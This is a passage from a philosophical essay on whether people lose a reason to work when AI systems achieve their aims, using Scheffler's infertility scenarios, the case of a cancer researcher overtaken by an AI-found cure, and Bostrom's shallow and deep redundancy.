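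Scheffler concludes from his scenarios that in some ways people care more about the existence of unborn strangers than about their own survival, since they take their own deaths fairly calmly. Altshuler thinks this comparison is unfair because people have always known that they will die, and have chosen projects that fit into a human life or that others can finish. A fair comparison would involve immortals who suddenly learn that they will die. An immortal who was recording the death of every star would have to give up the project, and might not be calm about it.

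Scheffler had considered whether surprise explains the reaction to infertility. He argued that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. This answers the objection about surprise, but not Altshuler's point that projects are adapted to mortality. A last generation that had always known it was the last might have found projects to suit its situation, as mortals have.

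Altshuler also suggests that people care about future generations partly as a way of surviving. They want to leave traces that express who they were, and traces need somebody to recognize them. He draws on Derek Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree, so a person partly lives on in other people's memories and in what they do because of her. If Altshuler is right, an AI-run world full of people could still disappoint the researcher, because she might leave hardly any traces for them to recognize.

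### Work that is complete while it lasts

These objections work well for some practice projects and badly for others. The soprano who sings with her friends on Thursdays is in Alice's position, since the news that nobody will sing after her is sad but gives her no reason to stay home. The old tenor's position is different because he wants the carols to outlast him. Wolf could tell him to enjoy the rehearsals, and Timmerman could suggest that he help the poor. Both might be good advice, but neither would help the carols outlast him.

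The end of a tradition doesn't undo what came before. If a line of brewers ends in 2040, a brewer in 1890 still made good beer and taught apprentices who made more of it, which was most of what he hoped for. Even the last brewer's beer is worth making, though her teaching comes to nothing. A practice project can therefore fail gradually, while a result project may be nearly worthless if people abandon it in the middle, since a partly developed cure may help nobody. That makes result projects especially vulnerable to a lack of successors, but only as long as people alone can finish them.

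### What do people actually care about?

All of this relies on guesses about how people would react. *Valuing the "Afterlife"* (Hiller 2023) argues that Scheffler's guesses don't support his comparison between concern for future people and concern for ourselves. In the infertility scenario, everyone alive will die at the usual time *and* nobody will come after them. Hiller compares this to a hiker who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If she has already lost the apples, losing the oranges will kill her, but that doesn't show that oranges matter more than apples, because losing the apples would also kill her if she had already lost the oranges.

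Hiller thinks a better question is whether people would choose a world in which everyone now alive lived on indefinitely and no new people were born. He suspects that many would, but he reports no survey of his own and says that philosophers should work with social scientists to find out. The evidence he cites is mixed. Economists and psychologists mostly find that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, which fits how little people have done about climate change. But some researchers think people discount their own futures similarly. Psychologists have also studied *generativity*, Erik Erikson's term for a concern for the next generation that tends to grow later in life, partly from a wish to leave a legacy. Hiller adds that shopping habits may not reveal what people value most deeply.

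Some survey data come close to Scheffler's question. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most didn't think going from 80 to 100 percent was a worse step than going from zero to 80. More did when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, which fits Scheffler's suspicion that horror at the deaths hides other reactions. But participants judged only how bad the outcomes were, and the researchers didn't ask whether they would still go to work.

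People's dismay at the prospect of infertility may also have little to do with their projects. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, points out that the last generation would have a terrible time, watching their plans fail and their friends die, and that we may simply be feeling sorry for them. If so, we learn less from this dismay than Scheffler hoped about what gives work its point, and little about a world where AI systems do the work and the next generation is healthy and numerous.

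### A cure in two years instead of ten

Suppose a researcher has worked on pancreatic cancer for twenty years and can see how to reach a cure in ten more. She then learns, on evidence she can't dispute, that an AI system will find one in two years. The disease kills more than 450,000 people a year worldwide, so a cure eight years sooner could save more than three million lives.

This is wonderful for patients. But the researcher also wanted some of their recoveries to be partly due to her. That can now happen only if the AI system uses her work.

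The researcher has lost a reason for working, and raising her morale wouldn't restore it. Scheffler's drug example shows this here too. A pill that convinced her the AI system would fail might send her back to the laboratory in high spirits, but she would be wrong to think patients were waiting for her results.

She may have lost what Bernard Williams called a *ground project*. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he described ground projects as closely bound up with a person's existence and giving her life much of its meaning. They give her reasons to go on living and to care about the future at all. Most people have several, and Williams thought a person would have to lose all or most of them to lose that meaning. He thought they could be unselfish, as when someone builds her life around justice or reform. An artist may also feel that he has to be the one who makes a work, without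 making it for his own benefit.

The researcher's work could easily be a ground project. She might have turned down better pay, chosen where to live and missed many family dinners because of it. Its aim was other people's health, but it shaped her own life because they needed something she could do.

AI can achieve a project's aim and still take away people's reason to work on it. This can affect result projects more than practice projects. If a factory makes better beer, a brewer who wants to brew still has a reason to brew tomorrow. But a researcher who cares only about the cure has no reason to spend money and mice on tomorrow's experiment if the cure will arrive on the same day whatever she does.

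In "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap", John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation threatens a part of meaningful work that people overlook. They start from the better-known worry about a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. An *achievement gap* is the reverse, where a machine produces something good and nobody has earned much credit for it. On their account, an achievement depends on how valuable the outcome is, how much the person did to bring it about, how much the person sacrificed for it and whether the person acted voluntarily. The cure is immensely valuable and the researcher freely gave up twenty years to look for it, but it isn't her achievement if she did nothing to bring it about.

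So it matters a lot whether she really did nothing. The AI system may have learned from her papers, in which case she contributed even if nobody can say how much. She might also still be able to help. If her data brought the cure forward by a month, that might save more than 35,000 lives. Real forecasts are also never as certain as the one in this story, and if the AI system had a one-in-five chance of failing, closing her laboratory would be reckless. Someone would also have to run the trials and get the drug to patients who live far from a good hospital.

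Her past work can also have been worthwhile even though it didn't lead to the cure. For twenty years, nobody knew that an AI system would find it first, and her approach was a sensible bet. Similarly, it is worthwhile for a lifeboat crew to stand by during a storm, even if no ship turns out to need rescuing.

### Shouldn't she simply be glad?

One might say that someone who really cares about patients should feel only delight at the news, and that her disappointment would show she cared more about herself than she admitted.

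She should certainly be glad. Suppose she could delay the AI system for nine years by filing a false safety complaint, and so reach the cure first. If she were seriously tempted, it would be fair to doubt that patients had ever been her main concern. Refusing at once would show that she cares more about them than about her own role in finding the cure, but giving up that role could still be a loss to her.

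In one of Timmerman's examples, a family spends years preparing to visit the Louvre. They take art history classes, and art becomes central to their lives. The museum burns down the night before their visit, so they go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better vacation than the one they planned. Timmerman thinks they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre. He argues that people can reasonably regret losing something they had good reason to expect, if it was central to who they are, even when they end up no worse off. He was writing about the end of humanity, but the same is true of a scientist who planned her life around work that nobody needs any longer.

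A harder objection is that her wish to contribute always depended on the patients' need. If you offer to help a friend move and he hires a moving company, your wish to help has lapsed rather than been frustrated, and you can spend the day on something else. Perhaps the researcher should see her own wish the same way, since she only wanted to help people if they were going to be ill anyway.

This seems right about what she wanted, but a free Saturday is much easier to fill than the rest of a career. Her wish can lapse without anyone wronging or thwarting her, and still leave her without what made her life make sense. She is right to be glad for the patients, but that doesn't help her decide what to do next.

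She may also have overestimated how much she was needed before AI. Timmerman points out that many qualified scientists want to do cancer research, so if one quits, someone similar will probably take her place and do about as well. He thinks it matters whether a person makes a difference, as well as whether she takes part in something good. By that standard, most researchers were making less difference than they hoped. If Charles Darwin had died young, biologists would probably still have had the theory of natural selection, because Alfred Russel Wallace had come up with it too.

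But Darwin still discovered natural selection, and a replaceable member of a successful team still helped to find the cure. The researcher overtaken by AI won't make a difference, and unless the AI system used her work, she won't have taken part in the discovery either.

### When the next project goes too

Scientists have always risked having a rival reach a result first. When it happens, they are miserable for a while and then start on something else. The researcher could do the same, and Timmerman would encourage her to look for work where she could make more difference. But that advice depends on there being people who need help that she can give. If AI systems are about to solve her next problem too, and the one after that, she can't recover by moving to another problem.

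In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes two stages of human redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines can do everyone's job, so people no longer need to work for a living. They can still put effort into other things, such as raising children, getting fit or learning about history. In *deep redundancy*, technology makes much of that effort unnecessary too. A drug might keep people fitter than exercise does, and a machine might teach or even look after their children better than they could.

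Under shallow redundancy, the researcher would lose her job but could still be useful as a volunteer or a neighbor. Deep redundancy would take away most of those roles too. In one respect she would then be worse off than in Scheffler's infertile world, where people have no descendants but still get sick and lonely, so she could help them. If AI systems met every such need, humanity might have a long and happy future, but she might have nobody to help. That is no reason to prefer the infertile world, since it would be monstrous to want people to suffer so that others could be useful.

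Even deep redundancy does not affect aims that a person has to achieve herself. The researcher may always have wanted to understand how a cell becomes cancerous, and AI might help her do it. She could build a new life around that aim, or around teaching or a choir, as people do when they retire.

It might be a good life, but she would have to become a rather different person to enjoy it. Timmerman discusses a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a treatment saves a young man's life and probably gives him sixty happy years, but wipes out his memories and replaces his values. Timmerman thinks the man may dread the treatment even if he should take it, because those years won't include what he cares about now. The researcher would keep her memories, so her change would be much milder. But she is fifty-two, and for two decades strangers' lives might have depended on her. She could reasonably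 dislike the thought of becoming someone who doesn't mind no longer being needed in that way.
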